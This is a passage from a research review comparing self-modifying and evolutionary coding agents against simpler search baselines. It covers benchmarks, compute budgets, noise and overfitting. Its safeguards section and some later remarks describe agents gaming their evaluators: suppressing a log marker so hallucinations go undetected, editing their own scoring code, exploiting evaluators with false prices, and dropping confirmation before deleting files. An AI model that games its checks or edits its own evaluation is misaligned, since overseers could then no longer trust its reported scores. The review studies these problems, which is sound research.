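HGM leads the DGM by about two tasks on each benchmark, which could easily be chance. But HGM uses much less computer time, partly because it runs tests and modifications in parallel.

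In a longer run with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench tasks, HGM raised the success rate from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the best agent on 207 tasks from a related benchmark that were not among the 500. It solved 40.1% of them, up from 34.8% for the first agent. SWE-agent, a system designed by people, solved 39.6% with the same language model, which is one task fewer. This supports the claim that the evolved agent matched a human design, but not that it was better.

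Wang and colleagues also prove that a system that knew every clade's true value could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable and that searching for proofs uses no resources. They define a clade's true value as how good its best agent is expected to become, but HGM estimates it by averaging past test results. A clade with one excellent agent and many poor ones could have a low average, although HGM reduces this problem by testing strong agents more often. The proof supports measuring clades, but it does not guarantee that HGM will make the same decisions as a Gödel machine.

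### Making the improvement procedure editable

Coding skill can help the DGM improve itself because modifying its own code is also a coding task. Getting better at writing poetry would not give an agent this advantage. The DGM also depends on a fixed procedure that people wrote for coding tasks, which turns test logs into instructions for the next change.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that procedure editable. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the work that the evaluator scores, and the meta agent modifies the whole program, including its own code. The table compares the extended system with the original.

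| Part | DGM | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's weights | Fixed | Fixed |
| Tools, prompts and way of working | Editable | Editable |
| Procedure for deciding what to change | Fixed | Editable |
| Choice of parents | Fixed | Fixed in the main experiments |
| Tasks and scoring | Fixed | Fixed |

Hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on Polyglot, about as much as the DGM had. In another experiment, each run had to improve at two other tasks together: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. For the robot task, the agents practised on rewards for walking forward, and the held-out test was to write a reward that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median test scores over five runs.

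| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM adapted to these tasks by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, meta agent never changes | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

Full hyperagents did significantly better than every other version except the DGM adapted by hand. Their result is still useful because they needed no manual adaptation. They also nearly always found rewards that made the robot jump, while the adapted DGM often produced rewards that made the robot stand tall instead.

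The scores of zero for paper decisions make the progress look greater than it was. The first agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the early gain came from learning the right format. An existing system designed by people scored 0.630, which is within the 95% confidence interval for hyperagents (0.590 to 0.750).

To test whether the meta agents had learned anything general, Zhang and colleagues moved them to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems. They stopped each meta agent from changing further and gave it 50 attempts to produce a better task agent.

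| Evolved parts carried over | Median gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent. Agents from the adapted DGM gained nothing in the same kind of test. The evolved meta agents had added a memory of what had worked and why, and code that tracked scores across generations. Both are useful for almost any task. But the task agents again started at zero because of their answer format, so some of the 0.620 comes from a simple fix to that format.

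The advantage also shrank over time. After 200 attempts in which the meta agents could keep changing, hyperagents with earlier experience scored 0.640 and those without it scored 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance. Earlier experience gave hyperagents a faster start, but the experiment does not show that improvements keep building on one another.

### Side effects and safeguards

Self-modification can make an agent worse in ways that its score does not capture, which some researchers call misevolution. In both the DGM and hyperagents, the agents ran in isolated environments with time limits, and the researchers kept a record of every change. In the DGM paper, Zhang and colleagues report no evidence of harmful behaviour. However, SWE-bench and Polyglot measure only coding, so an agent could, for example, stop asking for confirmation before deleting files and keep the same score.

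Isolation limits the damage an agent can do outside the experiment, but it doesn't prevent specification gaming. In a case study, Zhang and colleagues had the DGM work on hallucinated tool use, in which a language model writes as if it had used a tool when it had not. The agents improved the detection of these errors and eventually found ways to resolve them. However, if a detector identified the errors by a marker in the agent's log, an agent could get a perfect score by no longer writing the marker, while still hallucinating as often as before. Because agents can edit their own logging code, the detector has to rely on evidence they cannot alter.

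This is harder when the scoring code is among the files being evolved. Yu and colleagues apply the hyperagent idea to designing optimisation algorithms, and they list the evaluation protocol as part of the project that their agents edit. Unless the outer program keeps its own copy of the protocol, a higher score could come from an easier test.

The experiments did measure some side effects on the agents' ability to work. Some agents lost the ability to edit code, and SICA's run on SWE-bench broke down after 360 tests because its inputs had become too long for the language model. When the DGM evolved only on Python tasks, its agent did slightly better on Python and worse on other languages than an agent evolved on tasks in all the languages.

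One hyperagent's notes record an overcorrection. An early version, which the notes describe as too harsh, accepted only 25% of papers. Eleven generations later, a version accepted 94%, and its accuracy had fallen to 52%. Including accuracy in the score revealed the problem.

Faults in an agent's own code can also take several generations to repair. Weng and colleagues found that their version of the DGM took an average of five iterations to fix such bugs, compared with 1.4 for agents that could learn from a partner whose code worked.

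### Does a better coder make a better self-modifier?

Agents that are better at coding seem to break their own code less often when they modify it. The best evidence is the share of new agents that could still edit code in the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) experiment. This share was 51.3% in the full system, but only 32.5% when the first agent made every modification. It was also 32.5% in a version without an archive, where agents modified themselves but hardly improved at coding.

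A good self-modifier has to avoid damage and also choose changes that later versions can build on. Two ancestors of the DGM's best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. Always modifying the highest-scoring agent also did worse than spreading modifications across more agents. Both results fit the weak correlations Wang and colleagues found.

Those correlations may understate the link, because the agents used different language models for modifying themselves and for taking the tests. In the SWE-bench experiment, they used GPT-5 for the modifications and the weaker GPT-5 mini for the tests. The DGM's Polyglot run similarly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the modifications and o3-mini for the tests. An agent's score therefore partly measures how well its tools suit a model that makes no modifications.

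Outside coding, the case for a link between task skill and skill at self-modification is much weaker. The hyperagents' task agents had become good at judging papers and designing rewards, but transferring them to mathematics grading without the evolved meta agents brought little reliable benefit. A designer who wants better self-modifiers should therefore score each agent on its descendants' results as well as its own. This takes time because a new agent has no descendants, so even HGM has to begin with the agent's own results.

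## Whether evolution beats simpler search at equal cost

The self-modifying agents of the last section usually beat the agent they started from, but a simpler search with the same budget might have done so too. The simplest alternative is independent sampling, which keeps the best of many separate attempts. Several studies from 2026 compare the two, and the results depend on the task, the language model and how they measure cost.

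### No Free Lunch

No search method can be best on every problem. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that any two search algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, write the theorem as

Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b)))

where both sums run over every problem f. Y(f, m, a) is the list of scores that algorithm a obtains in m evaluations, and c turns that list into a measure of performance, such as the best score. δ equals 1 if the measure is k and 0 otherwise. Each side therefore counts the problems on which an algorithm achieves result k, and the two counts are equal for every k.

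The theorem assumes a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores, with every way of assigning scores to candidates equally likely. The algorithm learns about the problem only from the scores, and scoring the same candidate twice counts as one evaluation. Performance depends only on the scores found, not on computing time.

Suppose the candidates are the four two-bit strings and each scores 0 or 1, which makes 16 possible problems. The string 00 scores 1 in eight of them, and its neighbour 01 scores 1 in four of those eight. A good score for 00 therefore gives no information about 01, and no rule for choosing the next string can help.

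Algorithms can differ on a narrower class of problems. Suppose the score is the number of bits that match a hidden two-bit target. One search always tries 00, 01, 10 and 11 in that order. The other also starts with 00 but then uses the score. A score of 0 means the target is 11, and a score of 1 leaves only 01 and 10. The four possible targets define four problems, which belong to a larger set of 12 that contains every way of scoring one string 2, two strings 1 and one string 0.

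| Problems | Average tries, fixed order | Average tries, using scores |
|---|---|---|
| The four with a hidden target | 2.5 | 2 |
| The other eight | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| All 12 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A sharper version of the theorem covers any set of equally likely problems. All algorithms have the same average performance on the set exactly when reshuffling any problem's scores among the candidates always gives a problem in the set. The 12 problems meet this condition, but the four with a hidden target do not. Of the 65,535 possible sets made from the 16 problems with scores of 0 and 1, only 31 meet it.

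The problems people want to solve are not a random set, so Igel and Toussaint also looked at realistic restrictions. A set fails the test if none of its problems has the steepest possible jump between neighbouring candidates, or if none has the maximum number of local optima. Most practical problems have limits of this kind, so some methods can be better than others on them.

The no-free-lunch theorem does not identify the better method. Wolpert and Macready say that a problem's structure justifies an algorithm only if someone knows the structure and chooses the algorithm to suit it. They also warn against generalising from tests on a few sample problems. Anyone who claims that evolution works better therefore has to name a class of problems and compare the methods on it. A language model also receives a description of the task before the first evaluation, which is information the theorem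 assumes no algorithm has.

### Nine problems at $20 each

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two baselines on nine mathematical problems from the first AlphaEvolve paper. One baseline was independent sampling. The other, sequential conditioned sampling, generates programs in batches of 20. After the first batch, the prompt for each new program includes three programs chosen at random from those in the previous batch that ran without error, regardless of their scores. After ten batches, the process starts again from scratch.

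Every method had a budget of $20 per problem and used Google's Gemini 2.5 models. They all received the same prompt, which contained very little mathematical advice. The table gives their best results.

| Problem | Better | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
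| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | Lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

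Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems. Conditioned sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four, lost on three and tied on the other two, where independent sampling also tied. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so a different run could have changed several of these results. The results are evidence against a large and consistent advantage for ShinkaEvolve at this budget, but they do not show that the baselines are better.

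Gideoni and colleagues took care to run ShinkaEvolve well. They adjusted some of its settings because the defaults were not competitive, and Robert Lange, the ShinkaEvolve paper's first author, helped with the runs. The baselines took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because a computer can test many independent programs at once.

Tests outside mathematics gave similar results. Each baseline beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimisation tasks, with 50 programs per method. In ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, conditioned sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, in six, while independent sampling did so in only two. Seeing earlier programs seems to have helped in the competitions, even though conditioned sampling did not favour the better programs. A further test on designs for AI agents mainly showed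 how noisy the scores were.

### Hints and the choice of search space

In the circle-packing task, 26 circles must fit into a unit square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for this task contains a lot of advice. It gives the best known total as 2.635, suggests larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges, and names software that can optimise the radii.

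ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt and in one of three with a minimal prompt. Six runs are too few to show that the hints helped, since a split this favourable to them would arise by chance about one time in five. But many papers compare systems that had different prompts, and some of the differences they report may come from the hints.

Giving every method the same hints does not fully solve the problem either. When Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve's prompt to the baselines, independent sampling's score fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and conditioned sampling's from 2.6359 to 2.621. They suspect the prompt was written to correct ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes, which would make it less useful to methods that make different ones. A minimal prompt avoids this bias, but it may not show how well each system can do with good hints.

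People also choose the search space, and this choice can matter more than the search. The uncertainty inequality concerns how soon a function and its Fourier transform, which breaks the function down into waves, can both stop being negative. The usual approach is to build the function from four standard polynomials and search for the best mixture. AlphaEvolve did this and lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and ShinkaEvolve and both baselines matched that result.

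Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight polynomials and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, all three methods reached a bound of 0.3482. The reformulation lowered the bound by 0.0039, about 20 times the improvement from searching within the old formulation. Restricting a search space makes results worse. When no circle could have a radius above 0.1, all three methods stopped at a total of 2.514.

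An evolutionary coding agent normally can't make such a change, because the search space is part of the fixed evaluator. So anyone comparing an evolved result with an older one needs to check whether both searches covered the same space.

### One run or forty

Oved and colleagues studied how the number of runs affects a comparison, using their logs of OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, with 40 runs of 200 iterations per task. Most papers report one run, or at most three.

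If M₁(t), M₂(t) and so on are the best scores in each run after t iterations, the result of k runs is

B(k, t) = max(M₁(t), M₂(t), …, M_k(t))

and it uses k × t proposals. The 40 logged runs give the average of B(k, t) without any new experiments. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest as v₁ to v_n, and write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. Then

expected best of k = [v_k × C(k−1, k−1) + … + v_n × C(n−1, k−1)] / C(n, k)

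because v_j is the best of a group whenever the other k−1 members come from the j−1 runs below it.

Suppose one agent scores 1, 2, 3 and 10 in four runs, and another scores 5 every time. With one run, the first agent's expected score is 4, so the second ranks higher. With two runs, the first agent's expected best score is (2 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 10 × 3) / 6, or about 6.3, while the second's is still 5. The second agent is therefore the better choice for a user who can do only one run, and the first for a user who can do several.

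On Cloudcast, the broadcast-planning task, the recorded ranking changed in this way. The table gives expected scores in thousandths, with ranks in parentheses.

| Agent | One run | 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 1.19 (3) | 1.82 (1) |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 (2) | 1.52 (3) |
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 (1) | 1.59 (2) |

EvoX may have moved to first place partly because its top Cloudcast program gave false prices, as the later audit found. With that program removed, EvoX's best score was 1.05 times that of independent sampling and AdaEvolve's was 1.06 times, so EvoX may not lead. The logged data also show a small reversal on Heilbronn triangles, where the audit found no faulty programs. AdaEvolve led there with one run, 0.0304 to 0.0296, and EvoX led with 40, 0.0352 to 0.0350.

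The best way to divide a fixed budget into runs also differs between agents. With about 800 proposals on PRISM, the task of scheduling requests to language models, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22 iterations. A comparison that gives both agents the same number of iterations per run will therefore suit one better than the other. Oved and colleagues found these splits only after analyzing the full set of runs, and know of no way to predict the best split in advance.

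### Counting tokens instead of proposals

Two methods may use very different amounts of computing even with the same number of runs and iterations. In their follow-up, Oved and colleagues counted tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes and that providers charge for. With gpt-5-mini, one evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens on average, depending on the agent and the task, while one independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000.

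Most of the difference comes from the prompt. An evolutionary prompt contains the current program and others from the archive, and these programs tend to grow during a run, while the prompt for an independent sample needs only the task description. Agents also retry failed calls and make extra calls to guide the search, so a proposal took between 1.3 and 1.8 calls on average. Counting calls instead of proposals would not make the comparison fair, because later calls have longer prompts.

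On the Heilbronn triangle problem, AdaEvolve uses far more tokens than independent sampling to produce the same number of programs. The task is to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Each AdaEvolve proposal used about 34,100 tokens and each independent sample about 4,100. If both methods produced 8,000 programs, AdaEvolve would use 273 million tokens and sampling 33 million.

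An equal-token comparison gives each method 33 million tokens. Sampling can still generate 8,000 programs, but AdaEvolve can make only about 970 proposals, which could be split into five runs of 194 or ten runs of 97. The study uses whichever number of runs gives the highest expected best score. AdaEvolve kept most of its lead, with a best result 1.32 times that of sampling at equal proposals and 1.23 times at equal tokens.

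The table gives the range across the three agents for each task, after the audit had removed programs that exploited the evaluators.

| Task | Evolution ÷ sampling, equal proposals | Evolution ÷ sampling, equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Cloudcast | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
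| PRISM | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At equal token counts, evolution's advantage over sampling was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 pairs of agent and task. In the other three, all on Heilbronn triangles, it was 23% to 28%. Sampling beat evolution in only one pair, OpenEvolve on Cloudcast, and that difference could be due to chance.

Oved and colleagues conclude that the evolutionary advantage largely vanishes once they match tokens and remove exploits, but in their figures matching tokens reduced it only slightly. The average ratio fell from 1.09 to 1.07, and 11 of the 15 pairs were already within 5% at equal proposals. Removing exploits had a much larger effect in the worst case, where it cut AdaEvolve's ratio on transaction scheduling from 5.06 to 1.02. Extra samples made little difference because sampling had nearly stopped improving. The last doubling of the number of samples added nothing on circle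 packing and less than 4% on any task.

The same percentage gain can also matter more on one task than on another. In circle packing, evolved packings score near 2.636, so a 4% lead puts the best independent sample at about 2.53. Researchers in this field would consider that packing poor because they compete over the fifth decimal place. On a scheduling task, a 4% gain may not be worth the effort of finding it.

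### Where evolution has the stronger case

The equal-token comparison ended at 28 to 48 million tokens, when the independent samples ran out. By then it had used only about a fifth of the evolutionary data, and the evolutionary curves were still rising, so Oved and colleagues describe the margins as lower bounds. A user with a larger budget could expect evolution to gain more, but the study did not measure how much.

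The advantage also depends on the language model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the equal-token ratios were similar to those with gpt-5-mini, at 1.17 to 1.26 on Heilbronn triangles and 1.01 to 1.07 on circle packing. With gemini-2.5-flash, evolution did far better on the three systems tasks, by 30% on average. Its ratio on Cloudcast was 1.53 to 1.59, whereas with gpt-5-mini the two methods were nearly level. Results from one model therefore don't reliably show whether evolution helps on a task.

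A method that builds on earlier work should have an advantage on tasks that allow a long series of improvements. Yang and Shi (2026) tested this in *Lineage Is Memory* by comparing two methods that differed only in which program or prompt the language model edited. One always edited the original, and the other edited the best version so far. Each was limited to eight evaluations for prompts and 12 for code.

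Editing the best version raised accuracy on unseen cases by an average of 23.8 percentage points over seven tasks. It beat the rival method even when the language model saw only four failures at a time and the rival received a summary of every failure. An improved candidate keeps the rules found so far, so the next four failures tend to reveal something new. But five of the seven tasks were artificial, and the search had to discover rules missing from the original. Yang and Shi acknowledge that this favours building on earlier edits.

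A search can build on its best program without islands or an archive. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) kept a single program, asked a language model for up to 512 separate edits of it, and replaced it with the best edit if that edit scored at least as well. This is a (1 + 512) evolution strategy, so it is still an evolutionary algorithm, though a very simple one.

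Beck and colleagues compared their evolutionary method with repeated edits of the original program. Each method had three runs and the same number of model responses, but not necessarily the same number of tokens. The evolutionary method did better on circle packing, where its best total was 2.63598. It also found the best result on Erdős' minimum overlap problem, 0.380898, which is slightly better than AlphaEvolve's 0.380923. There was no clear difference on sums and differences of sets. The results support using selection and inheritance, but they give no reason to make the method more complex.

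The largest gap in favour of a complex system is on the kissing number, the maximum number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve reached 593, while both of Gideoni and colleagues' baselines reached 438. The language models often built arrangements from scratch instead of extending known ones, and an iterative search might overcome this tendency.

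We can't credit the gap between AlphaEvolve's 593 spheres and the baselines' 438 to evolution alone. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown, but Gideoni and colleagues think it was probably much larger than $20 and came with more expert knowledge. ShinkaEvolve is also evolutionary and reached only 402. AlphaEvolve improved on the previous record of 592 by one sphere, so nearly all of the gap is between the baselines and that earlier record.

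Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold at larger budgets. They cite later work by Tsoukalas and colleagues in which a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding mathematical proofs when each experiment cost hundreds of dollars. This is some evidence against complex systems outperforming simple ones at larger budgets, but finding proofs is a different task from improving a construction.

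### What a fair report contains

For a fair comparison, researchers should state which class of problems their claim covers and how they chose the test problems. They should give every method the same language model, starting program, search space and evaluator. They should publish the full prompts and, if one system normally has expert hints, include results with and without them. If they tune one method, they should tune the others with similar effort and report the resources used for tuning.

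A comparison should report the tokens each search used, including those for retries and failed programs, and the resources used for evaluation. At equal tokens in the Heilbronn example, sampling tests 8,000 programs and AdaEvolve about 970. If each test took one minute on one machine, sampling would need 133 hours of testing and AdaEvolve 16. An equal-token comparison would then favour sampling by ignoring its extra testing time. The fairest budget limits whatever is scarce for the user, whether that is money, machine time or hours until a deadline.

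Results should include every run, along with the average score and the expected best score for several different numbers of runs. A curve of score against cost shows whether a method had levelled off or was still improving when the money ran out. Results should also give scores in their original units, alongside the best known result, because a ratio alone can make a decisive gain look trivial. Most of this requires no new runs if the agent already logs its calls and scores.

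At least two controls are necessary. Independent sampling tests whether building on earlier programs helps, and repeated editing of the single best program tests whether the archive, islands and other additions help further. The winners of every method must also go through the same audit for exploits, because removing exploits from only one side would bias the result. These controls are still uncommon. Yang and Shi cite an audit of 27 systems that evolve code or settings for recommendation and ranking, and none had been compared with random search, or with repeated restarts from the original, on an equal budget.

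## Whether an evolved gain is new, repeatable and general

Even when evolution beats simpler search with equal resources, the higher score doesn't show what improved. Suppose a circle-packing program raises its total from 2.60 to 2.63. The language model may have written a new algorithm, changed a step size in the old one, or reproduced a good packing from its training data. On a task with test cases, the program may suit those cases better than others, and the gain would then disappear on new ones.

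*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these explanations by examining whole searches, not just the winning programs. Its dataset, EvoTrace, contains 121 runs of OpenEvolve, EvoX, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA, a system in which the language model writes down lessons from earlier attempts. Each run had 100 iterations and used one of five language models. Six of the 16 tasks are mathematical, such as circle packing, and the other ten are optimisation problems from programming contests. EvoTrace stores 10,672 programs with their parent programs, prompts and scores. The accompanying software, EvoReplay, can rerun parts of a search with one thing changed.

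### What the edits change

A language model labeled every edit from parent to child using nine types, often assigning several types to one edit. The most common type was adjusting constants. For example, one edit changed only the cooling rate in simulated annealing, a search method that accepts fewer harmful changes as it proceeds.

Other types of edit were more likely to raise the score. Compared with other edits, the odds of an increase were 1.55 times as high for replacing a core algorithm, 1.61 times for making the code more efficient, and 3.58 times for adding or removing an outside software library. With a ratio of 1.55, if 20% of other edits raised the score, about 28% of edits that replaced a core algorithm would.

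The figure for libraries is the least reliable. It comes from only 104 edits, and libraries were the only type where the language model's labels agreed poorly with a human's. An edit that imports a library often rewrites the algorithm as well, so the gain may not come from the library. Across all nine types, the language model and the human chose exactly the same labels for 74.5% of 200 edits, but those edits came from only three runs.

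Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that most of the search effort goes into types of edit that rarely help. But edits that set a new best score were 1.32 times as likely as edits in general to adjust constants. A new algorithm may also need different constants before it scores well, so changes to the algorithm and to its constants can depend on each other.

Few proposals were ancestors of the final program. The chain from the best program back to the starting one had a median length of six on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest problems. Most of the other proposals contributed nothing to the final program, although some may have helped as examples in later prompts.

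### Code that comes back

EvoReplay also compares each added line of code with the lines the search deleted earlier in the same lineage. In the median run, about 30% of added lines matched a deleted one. One search replaced a cooling rate of 0.99992 with 0.99988, restored the old value a few iterations later, then deleted and restored it again.

The 30% may overstate the repetition. The paper's main text describes these lines as exact copies, but an appendix says the rate also counts lines with different numbers and changes to comments or spacing. *EvoReplay*, the software page by Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, describes a separate mode that filters out numerical tuning, which would give a better measure of how often algorithms reappear.

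The share of re-added lines rose during 118 of the 121 runs. Some increase is expected because the list of deleted lines keeps growing. Restoring a line can also be useful, since it may repair damage caused by deleting it.

How a model writes its changes also affects how often lines reappear with different numbers. On one contest problem, such lines made up 20% of the changed code when a model edited the existing text, and 2% when the same model rewrote the whole program each time.

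### Replaying the breakthroughs

To test whether breakthroughs are repeatable, Pelleriti and colleagues chose 36 points at which a run had reached a new best score and gave a language model the original prompt from each point ten more times. At a typical point, all ten replies ran and passed the evaluator, but none matched the original program. The median score was 0.76 of the original score. They conclude that the gain is broadly reproducible even though the program is not.

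That ratio does not support the conclusion, because it ignores the parent's score. If the parent packs circles with a total of 2.60 and the breakthrough reaches 2.63, a reply that scores 0.76 of the breakthrough has a total of about 2.00. It has lost far more than the original edit gained. A better measure would be the share of the gain that the reply recovers:

share recovered = (reply − parent) / (breakthrough − parent)

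In one case, the replies reached 0.96 of the original score, but Pelleriti and colleagues classify them as a return to the parent. In another case, on circle packing, the replies almost exactly matched the breakthrough. Some breakthroughs are therefore repeatable, but the median ratio does not show how many.

### Separating structure from constants

The fourth test asks how much of a gain could have come from tuning. It treats a program as a structure s with a list of constants θ, and writes f for the score:

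program = s(θ)

ceiling(s) = the highest f(s(θ)) over all allowed θ

gap(s) = final best score of the run − ceiling(s)

Suppose a program from the middle of a run scores 0.60 and the run ends at 0.80. If tuning the earlier program's constants could raise its score to 0.75, the gap to the final score is 0.05, and tuning alone could have supplied three quarters of the later gain. If tuning could raise it to 0.82, the gap is negative, and the run could have reached its final score without changing the program's structure any further.

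To estimate the ceiling, a language model picks up to eight constants and suggests a range for each. The software then tries 24 settings. The first eight are random, and Bayesian optimisation chooses each of the other 16 using a statistical model of the scores so far.

Retuning improved 22 of 36 programs taken from the middle of runs. Pelleriti and colleagues compared 15 of the retuned programs, each with the best program its full run produced, and 13 matched or beat that program. In the most extreme case, a program for the Heilbronn triangle problem scored 0.886 after retuning, while the full run had reached only 0.521.

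These results suggest that users could often stop a search early and tune what it has found. However, the tuned programs already contained whatever structure the earlier iterations had discovered. The final programs were not retuned for the comparison, and retuning them might have raised their scores too.

The estimated ceiling can also be too low. In six of the 36 cases, the best of the 24 settings did worse than the program's original constants, so a positive gap may reflect poor tuning instead of new structure. The comparison covers only 15 programs, all from mathematical tasks. The results could differ on the contest problems, where the starting programs were already large.

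### Public and private scores

The ten contest problems come from *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that uses past contests run by the Japanese company AtCoder. The contests set tasks such as delivery routing, where nobody knows the best possible solution. An agent can score its program on public cases during the search, but hidden cases determine the final result. The benchmark converts the program's rank among human contestants into a performance figure, usually between 0 and 3,500, with a human average of 1,260.

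Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the public search and rescored them on the private cases. For five of the ten problems, the table shows how private performance changed from the starting program to the program with the best public score.

| Problem | EvoX | GEPA | OpenEvolve | ShinkaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ahc015 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2,194 |
| ahc024 | 0 | not scored | +1,606 | −1,610 |
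| ahc026 | 0 | 0 | +1,735 | +10 |
| ahc027 | −45 | −489 | −69 | +30 |
| ahc046 | 0 | 0 | −1,995 | 0 |

On ahc024, both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve raised their public scores, but on the private cases OpenEvolve gained about 1,600 points while ShinkaEvolve lost about as many. Each result comes from a single run, so the difference does not show that OpenEvolve is better suited to the problem. The large loss may have a simple cause, since a program that exceeds the time limit on some private cases could fall a long way in the ranking.

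Pelleriti and colleagues summarise 30 pairs of run and problem, in which private performance rose in nine, fell in nine and stayed the same in 12. They say that two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, but by their own counts, three did: EvoX (3 of 8), OpenEvolve (3 of 9) and ShinkaEvolve (2 of 6). Only three of the nine losses exceeded 200 points, and EvoX's were 45, 3 and 1, so serious overfitting was much rarer than the percentages suggest. However, a user could not have spotted it from the public scores.

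Gideoni and colleagues' finding that simple baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten such problems has the same limitation, because they used the public cases. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) instead reports performance on the private cases of this benchmark, with standard errors.

A model may have seen solutions to an old contest problem, so a good score on private cases doesn't rule out recall. Imajuku and colleagues compared models' results on contests held before and after their training data ended, and found no notable difference. A contest organiser also reviewed 12 of the strongest programs and found none that closely resembled human entries. Both checks used models from 2025 or earlier.

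A newly written problem is a stronger test because a system cannot have memorised its solution. Sakana AI reports that its ALE-Agent, which generates and refines many programs, won a live AtCoder contest with such a problem against 804 human participants. The agent could still have known standard methods such as simulated annealing.

A single win is weak evidence of generality. In the 2025 tests, the model o4-mini-high ranked in the top 11.8% of human contestants by AtCoder's rating, which rewards a few very good results, but in the top 22.3% by average performance over all 40 problems. Imajuku and colleagues recommend average performance for comparing AI systems.

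### Choosing among noisy scores

A score can also be too high by luck. Gideoni and colleagues studied this with agent scaffolds, which are programs that arrange several calls to a language model to answer a question. The searches chose scaffolds by their accuracy on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. Each scaffold answered every question three times. The test set was the 2025 competition.

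The three search methods were ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling and ADAS, an earlier system for designing agents. The scaffolds they chose all did worse on the test set than simple majority voting, which takes the model's most common answer from five or ten attempts at the same question. The scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the two competitions, compared with about 5 for majority voting. The 2025 questions were probably harder, but this would affect every method.

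Gideoni and colleagues then evaluated the chosen scaffolds ten times. Accuracy on the 2024 questions was lower than it had been on the same questions during the searches, so luck must have contributed to the original scores. Independent sampling had seemed better than ShinkaEvolve, but neither had a clear lead after the repeats.

A small calculation shows how luck can produce a gap of this size. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a score to 0.5 points takes about 60 evaluations of each question. With three evaluations, it would be about 0.5 × √(60/3), or 2.2 points. Suppose a search tests 50 scaffolds whose true accuracy is 40%. With normally distributed errors, the highest of 50 scores lies on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean:

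expected best score = 40 + 2.25 × 2.2 ≈ 45%

The winner scores 5 points above its true accuracy, even though all the scaffolds are equally good. With 1,000 scaffolds, the expected overestimate would be about 7 points. Noise also hides real improvements. If one of the 50 scaffolds had a true accuracy of 42%, it would come first only about 11% of the time.

When validation data is reused, a program may come to fit those particular examples, and repeated evaluation does not remove this bias. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that this can in principle create a large gap between validation and true performance. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites an experiment on machine-learning competitions in which choosing the final program by test score instead of validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Nobody could choose this way in a real competition, but the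 increase measures how much agents lose by choosing on validation scores.

### Testing the leaders again

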